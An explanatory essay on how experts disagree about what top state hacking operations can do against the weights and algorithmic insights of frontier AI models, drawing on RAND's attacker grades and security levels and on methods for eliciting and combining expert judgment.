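# Expert disagreement about what state hackers can do, and how defenders should plan for it

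## The targets, the attackers and the words used to grade them

State hackers are intelligence services, military units and groups working for them that break into computer systems, mostly to copy information and sometimes to cause damage. Experts largely agree about what amateurs and criminals can do to a well-run network, but disagree about what the strongest state hackers can do to a very carefully defended target. The target's owner still has to plan, often years ahead, because secure buildings and special hardware take that long to build.

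The fullest record of this disagreement comes from work on protecting frontier AI models, the most capable models of their time. For its report *Securing AI Model Weights*, the US research organisation RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts and listed protective measures at five levels, SL1 to SL5. Some of the experts thought the SL3 measures would hold against every existing attacker. Others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation, RAND's term for a top-priority effort by one of the world's most capable states. If the SL3 measures are enough, most of the spending beyond them is wasted. If nothing is enough, the more expensive measures may still stop lesser attackers, but they cannot protect against the attacker that planners proposed them for.

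### What a thief would take

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that training adjusts until the model works. A frontier model's weights fill terabytes of storage and are the product of everything the developer spent on computing power, data and research. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. By contrast, RAND estimated that running a finished model cost under half a cent for about 750 words. A thief with the weights needs only the computers to run them and the model's architecture (its structure before training), which the thief may be able to work out from the weights.

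According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, many safeguards are in a model's weights or in parts closely tied to them, so someone who stole the weights could remove the safeguards and distribute an unrestricted version at scale. The thief would also avoid any monitoring the company does on its own servers.

The owner also cannot get the weights back. A company can change a stolen password and a bank can cancel a stolen card, but the owner cannot disable a file that works on anyone's machines. The closest parallel is an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on such models, points out that nobody can recall them after release and that users can get round the built-in safeguards by further training. A theft puts the owner in the same position against its will. RAND counted at least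 one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its day leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about a Meta model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024.

Those leaks were public. A state seeking an advantage over its rivals would have good reason to keep its copy secret, and the owner might not notice the theft because copying leaves the original in place. A stolen model loses value as newer ones overtake it. But much of ordinary corporate security relies on detecting intruders and cleaning up afterwards, which is too late once weights have been copied. Prevention has to work every time, so the dispute about rare and extreme attackers matters in practice.

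The main difficulty in stealing a model's weights is their size. Terabytes are slow to move and fairly easy to watch for, and most staff who use a model never need to read the whole file. Size does not protect algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind better models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a second RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), describes how this knowledge is found in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. Some of the most valuable insights could be overheard in a phone call. Such insights reduce the computing power needed to train models. Between 2012 and 2023, the amount a language model needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months. A stolen insight is less immediately useful than stolen weights, since the thief still needs computers, data and engineers to exploit it, but it can improve every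 model the thief trains afterwards.

### Five grades of attacker

To let experts talk about the same opponent, RAND defined five grades of operational capacity. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reuse them unchanged.

| Grade | Comparable effort | Time | Budget for the operation | What the attackers start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure and no access |
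| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure but no access; an insider has access but far fewer resources |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people experienced in hacking, human intelligence, physical operations and other fields | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, interception of communications |
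| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built up over decades, plus the state resources of OC4 |

The grades apply to operations rather than countries, so a leading intelligence service appears in the table twice. RAND estimates that the top nations can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only the few operations that the most capable states make their top priorities. Whether a particular country could steal a model therefore depends partly on how badly it wants to. The figure of 100 a year looks reasonable in scale. RAND cites a *Washington Post* report that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, though that count does not show how many of them had 100 people working on them.

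Between OC4 and OC5 the staff grows tenfold and the budget a hundredfold. OC4 amounts to about 100 person-years of work, and OC5 to 3,000 if "years" means three. These numbers understate the increase, because the billion dollars is for a single operation and the attackers start with tools and footholds that earlier budgets paid for. For this reason, RAND warns against judging an attack by what it would cost to mount from nothing. A service that already has a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) pays very little to use it again.

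The definition of OC5 also includes skills "years ahead" of what the public knows. RAND set the grades in consultation with experts rather than by measurement. An expert who doubts that any service is still years ahead will find OC5 less frightening than one who accepts the clause, and the two may give different ratings even if they agree about every operation either has seen. The definition is nonetheless widely used. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for AI companies, is designed to protect against an attacker with the same 1,000 people, billion dollars and head start.

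### How attackers get in

An attack vector is one distinct way of getting closer to the target. RAND's 2024 catalogue lists 38, and a real operation usually uses several in sequence. Many are mundane, such as guessing a password or exploiting a server that hasn't been updated. A few others need explaining because they come up repeatedly in the experts' arguments.

A zero-day is a software flaw that the maker does not yet know about, so no fix exists and even a fully updated machine is open to attack. Brokers sell zero-days for between $10,000 and $2.5 million each. Monitoring software and a modest second line of defence may well stop an attacker who has two zero-days, but an attacker who has 50 can break the monitoring software too.

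Some owners respond with an air gap, the physical separation of a network from all outside networks, including the internet. Data still has to get in and out, often on USB drives, and malicious code can travel the same way.

In a side-channel attack, the attacker learns secrets from a machine's timing, power use, sounds or radio emissions, without needing a flaw in its software. TEMPEST is the name for both the emissions problem and its countermeasures. These signals carry little information, and many experts consider it infeasible to leak terabytes of weights through them. But the key that decrypts the weights is tiny, and RAND cites researchers who extracted decryption keys from outside a room using $3,000 worth of equipment.

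In a supply chain attack, the intruder reaches the target through a supplier. The SolarWinds attackers tampered with a product that many organisations used, and the breach affected Microsoft, Intel, Cisco and several US government departments, including the Pentagon. An insider is someone with legitimate access who takes or gives away what they should protect, whether for money, out of conviction or under threat. Some never learn whom they are helping. RAND notes that a recruiter can pose as anybody and can fit the story to the employee's beliefs, for instance by appealing to a researcher who thinks AI is moving too fast.

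Stuxnet, the malicious code that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme, combined several of these methods. It used at least four zero-days. According to press reports that RAND cites, its operators also attacked five vendors and set up front companies to get a mechanic with a USB drive into the enrichment plant at Natanz.

### Five levels of defence

Each security level has a goal, which names the attackers that a system at that level should withstand, and what RAND calls a benchmark, a list of the measures it estimates are the minimum for reaching that goal. The levels are cumulative. From SL3 upwards, the benchmarks also require a set number of independent security layers, each of which should hold even if all the others have failed.

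- SL1: the system can likely thwart amateurs (OC1). The list consists of things like multifactor login and standard commercial security products.
- SL2: it can likely thwart most opportunistic professionals (OC2). The company follows industry best practice everywhere, without gaps, and keeps the weights on servers, never on laptops.
- SL3: it can likely thwart criminal syndicates and insiders (OC3). Staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying hard, and there are two independent layers.
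- SL4: it can likely thwart most standard operations by leading state services (OC4). Hardware limits how fast data can leave, and there are four layers.
- SL5: it "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5). Apart from production use, the weights stay on a completely isolated network, and there are eight layers.

RAND uses "can likely" for the first four levels but weaker wording for the fifth, SL5. In 2024 it judged that no one could yet achieve SL5, partly because some of the necessary equipment did not exist. Thiergart and colleagues belong to a task force that wants AI companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define a parallel scale for algorithmic insights, based on the same five attackers. A company may reasonably be at different levels on the two scales, such as level 4 for its weights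 and level 2 for its insights.

The difference between a level's goal and its list of measures also explains why some experts in RAND's report called SL3 sufficient against intelligence services, even though SL3 is by definition aimed at criminals and insiders. They thought that RAND's list of SL3 measures, properly carried out, would achieve far more than the SL3 goal. Experts at the other extreme thought that even the SL5 list would not achieve the SL5 goal.

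### Four kinds of expert

The people these studies consulted come from roughly four lines of work. The divisions are loose, and some people have worked in more than one field.

Offensive security specialists break into systems for a living. They test clients' defences with permission, and sometimes hunt on their own account for flaws to report or sell. They regularly see defences fail. RAND quotes Mark Dowd, one of the best-known flaw-hunters, as saying that against a persistent attacker "the attack surface is the vulnerability". He means that if outsiders can reach a system in enough places, such an attacker can expect to find a flaw in one of them. These specialists see less of the other methods available to a state, because a tester works under contract on agreed systems and does not blackmail guards or tap undersea cables.

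Defensive security staff handle the day-to-day protection of a company or an agency. Thiergart and colleagues list several among their contributors, including Jason Clinton of Anthropic and Dane Stuckey of OpenAI. Most of the incidents defenders handle are ordinary. Google Cloud, cited by RAND, found that weak passwords were behind nearly half of the security incidents on its customers' accounts. Defenders know which measures stop these everyday attacks and which ones their coworkers quietly bypass. What they know about attackers comes from attacks that somebody detected.

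AI researchers know what the weights can do, who has to work with them and how much a restriction would slow experiments. They also know how their own software gets built. RAND describes machine learning tools as less secure than most software engineers are used to, developed quickly and with large amounts of unaudited outside code. Few AI researchers have had to deal with an intelligence service, so they mostly depend on the other three communities to tell them what attackers can do.

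National security specialists have run state operations or worked to stop them. One of them, Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency, contributed to the SL5 draft. These specialists have seen cases that never became public, and secrecy rules often prevent them from describing the evidence to others in the discussion. They are also used to treating buildings, radio emissions and employees' private lives as part of the same problem as software. In the work on algorithmic insights, some participants from traditional cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and shielded rooms were necessary or worth the money, while most of those with an intelligence background considered them essential against a state.

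## How experts were asked, and how far apart their answers were

Nobody publishes counts of how often intelligence services attack strongly defended targets or how often they fail. Researchers who want numbers have to ask people who might know, a practice called expert elicitation. The results depend on whom they ask, how they word the questions and how they handle conflicting answers. These choices explain some of the disagreement among the experts and hide some of it.

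### Thirty-two people and 190 scores

RAND interviewed 32 people for its 2024 study of model weights. Eighteen worked or had worked at frontier AI companies: eight senior security staff, six other senior staff, and four former employees who were now independent AI experts. The rest were six government national security staff who specialise in information security, six prominent experts from the security industry, and two specialists in insider threats.

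The panel was not a random sample, and could hardly have been one, since no register exists of people who know what a top-priority state operation looks like. But if government specialists tend to give exotic methods higher scores, a panel with twelve of them instead of six would have produced higher numbers from the same evidence.

RAND compiled its list of 38 attack vectors mainly from published work and the experts' suggestions, and looked for a real case of each. A vector without a public case could still be included if most of the experts who commented on it thought it was new but likely, or if several of them testified that it had happened in secret. Testimony is the only evidence for a small number of the listed vectors, all of them advanced state methods.

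The experts first estimated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how feasible the attacks were for each grade of attacker. RAND then showed them tentative scores and asked what they would change. Finally, it held workshops where the experts could argue about the scores face to face.

Combining 38 vectors with five grades of attacker gave RAND 190 scores to settle, and most experts commented on fewer than half of the vectors. RAND encouraged them to focus on the scores they thought wrong. That was a sensible use of their time, but it makes a missing comment hard to interpret, because an expert who left a score alone may have agreed with it, known nothing about the subject or run out of time. The published table doesn't show how many people commented on each score.

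Some experts gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so RAND could not calculate a true average. It instead published what it calls a conceptual "center of mass" of expert opinion, so the researchers' own judgment went into every number. They also disregarded scores that known cases contradicted, such as a claim that a group could not carry out an attack when similar groups had done so several times. The rule is reasonable, but it mostly pushes scores up, because public records can show that an attack is possible but not that a secret service is unable to carry it out.

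### What the published scores measure

Each score stands for a range of probabilities. A score of 1 means a chance of success of up to 20 percent, 2 means 20 to 40 percent, 3 means 40 to 60 percent, 4 means 60 to 80 percent and 5 means more than 80 percent. Here are RAND's scores for four of the vectors that matter most in the dispute about states:

| Attack vector | OC3: criminal syndicates and insiders | OC4: standard state operations | OC5: top-priority state operations |
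|---|---|---|---|
| Direct access to zero-days at scale | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Digital access to air-gapped networks | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Side-channel attacks, including TEMPEST | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Candidate placement (getting an agent hired) | 1 | 3 | 5 |

The scores for air gaps are the same for criminals and ordinary state operations, but two points higher for top-priority state operations (OC5). For candidate placement, the scores already rise between criminals and ordinary state operations, and the estimated chance goes from at most one in five for a criminal syndicate to more than four in five for a top-priority state operation.

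OC5 operations get the top score on 20 of the 38 vectors, OC4 operations on nine and OC3 operations on two. OC5 operations score below 3 on only two vectors: planting a deliberate weakness in the algorithms or products that control access, and a military takeover of the site. Nine vectors score 1 for OC3 but more than 1 for OC4 or OC5 (RAND counts eight in its text). Most of those nine involve people, buildings or hardware rather than software.

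RAND told its experts to count an attack as successful if it directly helped the attacker towards the weights, even if much work remained, so these numbers are not estimates of how likely a state is to steal a model. An operation that needs three such steps, each with an independent 50 percent chance, succeeds 12.5 percent of the time, but if any one of the three is enough, it succeeds 87.5 percent of the time. The scores don't show which of these situations a particular company is in.

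Each score also describes the chance that a single operation succeeds. If five intelligence services each try an attack with a 30 percent chance of success, which is a score of 2, and the attempts are independent, there is an 83 percent chance that at least one succeeds. An attack with a low score can therefore be a serious worry for a company that many states want to steal from.

The scores depend even more on the assumed victim. RAND asked the experts to imagine an average technology company at SL1, with only the security products that anyone can buy. If an attack consisted of overcoming a particular defence, they were to assume the company had that defence too. The score for air-gapped networks therefore presumably assumes an air gap, but not the guards, inspections and extra layers that a company at SL4 or SL5 would add.

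The score of 5 for zero-days at scale means that a top-priority operation would very probably make some progress against an ordinary company, which few people would dispute. The score does not show how the same operation would fare against four or eight independent security layers. RAND describes the experts' disagreement about that question but gives no numbers.

Each score combines three things: whether the target has the weakness, whether the attacker can exploit it, and whether the attacker would be willing to, given the resources and risk involved. Two experts could agree completely about what a service can do and still give different scores, because one thinks the service would not risk getting caught.

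### How an average hides a split

If ten experts each put an attack's chance of success at 50 percent, their average is 50 percent and the score is 3. If five say 10 percent and five say 90 percent, the average and the score are the same, although none of them believes the attack has an even chance of success.

A defender should treat these two panels differently. Everyone on the first panel agrees, so asking them to explain their answers would probably add little. On the second, at least half the experts are badly mistaken or are answering a different question, and finding out which could be worth more than another layer of equipment. The defender can save the money if the low estimates turn out to be right, but will need a much stronger defence than one designed for a score of 3 if the high ones are.

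RAND published the scores without the spread of individual answers, so a reader cannot tell whether the experts agreed on, for instance, the score of 3 for side-channel attacks by an OC5 operation. They may well have disagreed, because side channels were one of the two vectors on which opinions differed most.

Averages can also hide a minority view. If nine experts score an attack 1 and a tenth scores it 5, the average is 1.4, which rounds to 1. The tenth expert may be wrong, but may also be the only person on the panel who has worked on such operations. The rounding matters because RAND lists defences only against attacks that score above 1.

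Showing people the tentative scores may have narrowed the spread further. People who see a number before they make an estimate tend to stay close to it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. An expert who would have said 5 unprompted may see a tentative 3 and suggest a 4, or decide that 3 is close enough and not comment. RAND did ask for estimates before it showed any, which limits the problem. But without those first estimates, outsiders can't check how far people moved, or whether they were responding to a good argument or just to the number they saw.

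### Yes-or-no answers in the 2026 study

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published the second RAND study, on algorithmic insights, in July 2026. They used a different method from the first study, gathering expert opinion mainly through a two-day workshop held more than a year earlier, in May 2025, in San Francisco. Twenty experts took part, ten in person and ten by completing worksheets in their own time. The researchers also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each.

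The panel included four people from security engineering, four from security leadership, three specialists in human intelligence attacks (getting secrets through people) and three in hardware security. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list only one specialist in radio attacks, one in supply chain attacks and one AI researcher, so on several of the disputed methods, most panelists were judging a field outside their own.

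Two weeks before the workshop, the participants received definitions and a worksheet for rating the attacks and defences, which let them commit to an opinion before hearing anyone else's. The discussion followed the Chatham House rule, which lets people use what they hear but not reveal who said it. This probably helped people from companies and government talk openly, but it also means that readers can't connect an opinion with the experience behind it.

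The experts rated, in effect yes or no, whether each attack was feasible and whether defenders could mitigate it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues then combined the answers and converted them to a five-point scale. Yes-or-no questions are quick to answer and don't push people to be more precise than they can be, but the conversion changes what a score means.

Ten experts might all think an attack has a 55 percent chance of success. If a researcher asks them for probabilities, as in 2024, the score is 3. If the researcher instead asks whether the attack is feasible, all ten may say yes. The converted score is then 5, assuming it follows the share of experts who said yes, which is the natural method. If all ten put the chance at 45 percent, they may all say no, and the score drops to 1.

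On this scale, a 3 means that half the experts said yes and half said no, so the score measures how much they agree as much as how likely they think the attack is. In the 2024 table, a 3 means a 40 to 60 percent chance. Anyone comparing the two sets of scores could easily mistake a change in the question for a change in what attackers can do.

Nobody outside the project can currently make that comparison. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues refer readers to an appendix for the full scores, but that appendix contains no scores. It covers compartmentalisation, the practice of dividing secrets so that no employee knows them all.

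The researchers also calculated gap scores, which compare the experts' ratings of an attacker's capability with their ratings of the defences' strength. In the simplest version, an attack rated 4 against defences rated 2 has a gap of 2, which suggests the security level is too weak. A negative gap suggests the level requires more than necessary. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues used the results to adjust their five levels.

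This improves on scoring attacks against an average company because it takes the defences into account. But it assumes that a point of attack is worth the same as a point of defence, and yes-or-no answers don't guarantee that.

### Where the answers converged and where they scattered

In 2024 the experts agreed far more about the three weaker grades of attacker than about OC4 and OC5. They also gave fairly similar answers about ordinary digital attacks: running malicious code, stealing login details, and defeating or bypassing the access control system. The main exception was direct access to zero-days at scale, which RAND also classes as a digital attack. Opinions on that and on side channels varied especially widely.

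Answers varied widely on physical break-ins, supply chain attacks, human intelligence, and special ways of reaching data, such as wiretapping and crossing air gaps. RAND notes that each of these methods falls outside normal cybersecurity, gets little academic study, or is used by only a few kinds of attacker. Defenders can correct one another about stolen passwords because they all deal with them, but few have ever noticed an intelligence service placing an agent in a company.

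Some of the spread probably comes from experts not knowing what is already possible. RAND found that even some senior security experts were unfamiliar with certain tools or presumed that they couldn't work. It cites a USB cable, on sale for $180, that can give someone full remote control of a device, as an example of an attack that is easier than many professionals realise. If an expert doesn't know about the cable, their low score for that kind of attack is weak evidence of what intelligence services can do.

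Most experts were uncertain how feasible attacks specific to AI systems were in 2024 and how that would change. RAND marked all five AI-specific vectors, along with password cracking and social engineering (tricking people into helping), as liable to change very rapidly. The experts generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk that called for a lot of effort, but they disagreed about several of the ways a state might recruit or place one.

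The experts' views on defences followed a similar pattern to their views on attacks. They largely agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2. They differed on the details of SL3, where some wanted slightly more and others slightly less, and they disagreed more fundamentally about SL4 and SL5. One argument was about how many people should have access to the weights. Some experts insisted that the weights could not be secure unless that number was cut to perhaps the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified.

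RAND also describes a heated debate about limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Supporters considered the limits extremely useful and thought they need not get in the way of legitimate work. Opponents thought the limits wouldn't stop the theft and would severely harm legitimate work. A company could settle much of this dispute without secret knowledge of foreign intelligence services. It could install the limits on one system, measure how they affect its researchers' work, and pay a skilled team to try to get around them.

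Experts agreed more readily on which measures belonged on a list than on which ones mattered most. Agreement on a list can therefore be weaker than it looks, because two people may both accept it while one thinks the guards matter most and the other thinks the software does. The two items with overwhelming support were modern, well-run basic security infrastructure and confidential computing, which keeps data protected inside special hardware even while a program is using it. In mid-2024, confidential computing was not ready for production use with AI chips.

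The 2026 panel also agreed about the lower levels and disagreed about the higher ones, where views on physical security differed by professional background. But its members agreed more about human intelligence than the 2024 experts had, and consistently named it the highest-priority threat. This may be because the two studies dealt with protecting different things, since people can leak insights in conversation but not weights. It may also be because the experts were asked different questions, since people can agree that a threat deserves priority and still disagree about how often it would succeed.

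The 2026 panel thought even amateurs could carry out several of the attacks that worried it: those using exposed passwords, badly configured systems, former employees, social engineering and tampered software components. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute this mostly to human and process failures by defenders. A state could therefore steal a company's secrets without the experts learning anything about its best methods.

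Part of the 2026 disagreement was about whether a given company's secrets were worth the disruption of strict security. People on both sides generally accepted that strict security was necessary and expensive, though some emphasised the need and others the expense. Better intelligence about foreign services would not resolve this disagreement, although it is easy to mistake for one about what those services can do.

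Polls of security professionals show much more agreement, at least on some questions. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) used anonymous polls from AI security workshops to inform *AI 2027*, a scenario of how AI might develop through 2027. There was strong consensus that a state would steal a frontier US model before 2030. Respondents also agreed that companies would probably need government help to reach SL5, and there was some consensus that this would take more than six months and a top-priority government effort.

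Answers to another question gave some indication that the United States was more likely than China to have foreign spies in its AI projects. They also suggested that even a group of 200 heavily scrutinised staff could plausibly include a spy or a coerced employee. Dean separately assumes that about 0.5 percent of US employees with access to the most valuable information are compromised, roughly the share of spies among the most important staff of the Manhattan Project. If each of 200 people independently had a 0.5 percent chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one was compromised would be 63 percent. The poll answer is therefore reasonable if Dean's rate is, though heavy scrutiny ought to lower that rate.

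The polls are weak evidence about the strongest attackers. "Security professionals at AI security workshops" could describe a dozen people or several hundred, and people who attend such workshops are probably more worried about AI theft than colleagues who don't. Answers to the question about theft before 2030 also depend on a state's motives and how careless the companies are, as well as on the state's ability. An expert who believes SL3 would stop everyone can still answer yes if they expect that some company won't reach SL3 in time. Dean reads the result as a sign of how weak current security is.

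Two experts who argue about whether a company has reached SL4 may be using different definitions of the level. Dean redefines the levels so that a company reaches one only if it has a 95 percent chance of stopping the matching attacker from stealing the weights within two months. RAND's definitions use the phrase "can likely thwart", with no percentage or deadline, and the OC5 operations it describes last for years. Dean's test is therefore stricter about probability but more lenient about time.

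### Close agreement on an ordinary system

An exercise at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, did more to keep participants from influencing one another. The 39 specialists sat at separate desks and worked in silence, according to *Modelling Cyber-Security Experts' Decision Making Processes using Aggregation Operators* (Miller, Wagner and colleagues, 2016). GCHQ had selected them from government and business. They included software architects, vulnerability researchers and penetration testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission.

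The specialists ranked ten technical attacks on a fictional but typical government computer system by how difficult each would be to complete unnoticed. They also rated 26 components that attackers would have to defeat or bypass, such as firewalls and antivirus software, on a scale from 0 to 100.

*Towards a More Systematic Approach to Secure Systems Design and Analysis* (Miller, Appleby and colleagues, 2013) reports a trial run with six experts from CESG, then GCHQ's information security arm. The experts worked out the ten attacks together, then ranked them without conferring. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's W, a statistic based on the sum of the six ranks each attack received. If all the experts choose the same order, the totals run from 6 for the easiest attack to 60 for the hardest. If their differences cancel out, every attack gets a total of 33. W compares the actual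 spread of the totals with the widest possible spread, so 0 means no agreement and 1 means complete agreement.

The six experts' rankings had a W of 0.82, against 0.12 for a set of random rankings. This corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.78 between pairs of experts' rankings. Miller and colleagues also found a coherent consensus when they combined the opinions of all 39 specialists in the main exercise.

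This agreement is consistent with a deeply divided profession, because the target was a fairly mainstream system of a kind these people knew from their work. Its most sensitive data rated a 3 on the British government's scale of how much damage a breach would do, which runs from 0 to 6. The attacks were technical ones that didn't involve bribed employees or radio emissions. RAND's experts also agreed under these conditions.

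Rankings also leave out how likely the attacks are to succeed, which is what experts on state attackers dispute. Suppose one expert gives the ten attacks chances of success between 1 and 10 percent, and another gives them chances between 50 and 95 percent. If both put the attacks in the same order, W is 1. The order may be enough for somebody deciding which weakness to fix first, but somebody deciding whether to pay for SL5 needs to know which expert is closer to the truth, and the rankings don't show that. The ratings from 0 to 100 don't show it either, because the organisers deliberately gave the scale no absolute meaning.

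The exercise did produce a useful idea about how experts judge a whole attack from its parts. GCHQ's technical staff suspected that an attack's difficulty depends largely on its hardest step. Miller and colleagues tested this with an ordered weighted average, which sorts the steps by difficulty and weights each one by its place in the order. In their worked example, an expert rated the five steps of one attack at 70, 40, 40, 25 and 20.5. The plain average is 39.1. With weights of 0.33, 0.27, 0.20, 0.13 and 0.07, starting from the hardest step, the weighted average is 46.59.

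A computer then searched for the weights that best reproduced the experts' rankings. Weights fitted to half of the experts gave rankings that correlated strongly with those of the other half, so the method had captured something the experts shared and not just the habits of a few.

If experts judge state operations in a similar way, a disagreement about one hard step can dominate their view of the whole attack. Raising the hardest step in the example from 70 to 100 adds 9.9 points to the weighted figure but only 6 to the plain average. Two people may therefore agree on nearly everything about an operation and still reach quite different conclusions because they disagree about whether the service can cross an air gap.

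### Can anyone test the experts?

The Delphi method is a more careful way of combining opinions than asking for comments on a draft. As Miller and colleagues describe it, experts answer in several rounds. After each round, they see an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and can then change their own answers. The process stops when it meets a condition set in advance, such as a fixed number of rounds or a certain degree of agreement.

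As in a Delphi study, people in RAND's procedure saw earlier results and could respond. But RAND also held workshops where everyone knew who was speaking, and it let people comment on whichever scores they liked. A full Delphi study would have collected an answer from every expert on every question, and could have reported how the spread of answers changed from round to round.

Delphi has a particular weakness on this subject, though, because it relies on experts persuading one another with reasons, and those with the most relevant experience often can't give theirs. A former intelligence officer can write "5" on the form but may not be allowed to explain that a colleague once did what the question describes. The others then see an extreme score without an argument and may reasonably ignore it. If the officer moves towards the group to avoid standing out, the final answers will agree more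 closely but be less accurate.

Another approach gives some experts more influence than others. Miller and colleagues describe a scheme by Tan and Li that takes account of professional status and how credible each opinion seems. But status is only an indirect sign of accuracy, and experts who disagree about what state hackers can do will probably also disagree about whose opinion is credible.

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that tries to measure experts' accuracy directly. Alongside the real questions, the experts answer test questions whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. For each one, an expert gives a middle estimate and a range that should contain the true value 90 percent of the time. On 20 test questions, a well-calibrated expert's ranges should contain the true value about 18 times. An expert whose ranges contain it only eight times is badly overconfident.

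Cooke's method also rewards narrow ranges, because anyone can be right by giving a range as wide as zero to a billion. Each expert's weight is their calibration score multiplied by a score for how informative their ranges are. Experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight.

Weighting experts by their results on test questions could break the tie in the panel where five said 10 percent and five said 90 percent. If the five who said 90 percent earned four-fifths of the total weight, the combined estimate would rise from 50 to 74 percent and the score from 3 to 4. If the other five earned that share instead, the estimate would fall to 26 percent and the score to 2.

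Suitable test questions are hard to find. They must be close enough to the real subject that doing well on them suggests expertise in it, and the experts must not already know the answers. Such questions can be found for everyday security. Miller and colleagues mention a study by Chan in which eleven experts chose and weighted signs of risk, and 41 companies then reported their protective measures and their security incidents over two years. The companies' risk scores correlated highly with the experts' judgments.

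Nobody can assemble 41 comparable cases of top-priority state operations against targets at SL4 or SL5. By definition there are only a handful of OC5 operations, and RAND judged in 2024 that no AI company could yet reach SL5, so the attacks the experts disagree about have not happened. Failed operations rarely become public. Famous successes such as Stuxnet can't be used as test questions because every expert already knows how they turned out.

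Researchers could ask easier questions, such as how many zero-days a software company will report next year or how long a hired team will take to get into a test network. The answers would at least show which experts are overconfident in general. But people who work on everyday attacks would probably do best, and Cooke's method would then give them the most influence over questions about side channels and planted agents, where they have the least experience.

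An intelligence agency could do better by writing test questions from its own secret files, such as how often its operations against isolated networks had worked, and putting them to experts with security clearances. It could then weight the experts by how accurately they answered questions on the subject in dispute. An AI company without access to the files would have to trust both the questions and the scores.

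## Three views of what the strongest intelligence services can do

The experts who disagreed about SL4 and SL5 hold roughly three positions. Some think no usable system can withstand a top-priority operation by a leading intelligence service. Others think one could, but only with measures that nobody had built when RAND interviewed the experts. A third group thinks thorough commercial security, roughly RAND's SL3 list, is enough against any attacker.

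Only the middle position has named advocates who argue for it at length. The strict versions of the other two come from RAND's unidentified interviewees and, on the pessimistic side, pseudonymous commenters online. Named people have made weaker claims in the same directions.

### The case that nothing would hold

*This World of Ours* (Mickens, 2014), a humorous column by a Microsoft researcher, is one well-known statement of the pessimistic view. It divides attackers into Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, and everyone else. A good password and some care with email will probably be enough against everyone else, but if the attacker is Mossad, "there's nothing that you can do about it". Mickens jokes that encrypting your web traffic won't help because the agency will replace your phone with a piece of uranium shaped like a phone.

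The joke reflects a serious argument that a state can avoid a system's strongest defenses and attack elsewhere. RAND sorts its 38 attack vectors into nine categories and notes that vectors from different categories often work as independent paths to the weights, so extra strength against one doesn't make up for a gap in another. If a company blocks each of the nine categories with 95 percent reliability, the chance that all nine defenses hold is only 63 percent. At 99 percent reliability it is 91 percent, but the company has to be that good at tasks as different as checking code, choosing suppliers and judging whether its staff are loyal. It also has to maintain that standard for years, because a lapse of a month can be enough for an attacker to get in.

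States can also use the law. In their talk *The AI Security Landscape*, Lahav and Nevo, two co-authors of RAND's 2024 study, say China requires anyone with a presence in the country to report newly found zero-days to the government quickly. They say the government then passes the flaws to its own hacking operations, which gives it more zero-days than any single organisation could find. RAND's estimates mostly assume that the thief is a foreign state working in secret, but RAND warns that a company's weights would be much harder to protect in a country whose own intelligence services use state power against domestic targets.

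Senior intelligence officials have sometimes sounded almost as pessimistic. Debora Plunkett, who headed the US National Security Agency (NSA) directorate that protected national security networks, said in December 2010 that "there's no such thing as 'secure' any more," according to Fox News. She expected the most sophisticated adversaries to go unnoticed on those networks. Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA and the CIA, told PBS correspondent Michels that the internet's open design gives hackers an advantage over people defending their data.

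Both officials had access to secret evidence, but neither said that theft was unstoppable. Plunkett concluded that the agency had to assume adversaries would get in and build its systems accordingly, which only makes sense if good design can limit what intruders reach. Hayden was talking about the internet, whereas the strictest plans for protecting model weights keep them offline.

Some people who have worked in high-security settings also argue that the measures that might work, such as complete isolation and fully trusted suppliers, would slow an AI company so much that a less careful competitor would overtake it. They say managers who ask for the highest level of protection therefore end up approving something weaker and calling it by the same name. RAND's SL5 list includes both a "completely isolated network" and strict limits on that network's external connections, which a pessimist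 could easily read as the start of such a compromise. If they are right, the company should put more effort into limiting the damage after a theft.

That prediction is reasonable for a company acting on its own, but weaker if a government pays for the security or requires it of every competitor. Mickens was also writing about people's email accounts, and he wanted researchers to spend more time on passwords and less on unlikely attacks. His column offers little guidance on a target with guards, special hardware and a large security budget.

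### The case for measures nobody had built

RAND concluded in 2024 that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible" and that carrying out the full list of measures would probably require help from the national security community. It believed that off-the-shelf products and standard industry principles could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. Some of the measures still needed to be developed, including a hardware security module (a tamper-resistant device that uses secret keys without releasing them) with an interface made for machine learning.

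RAND deliberately left out measures that needed novel research or might be impossible. Its conclusion was therefore about engineering that nobody had done yet, which is much more hopeful than saying that no system could ever withstand the strongest intelligence services.

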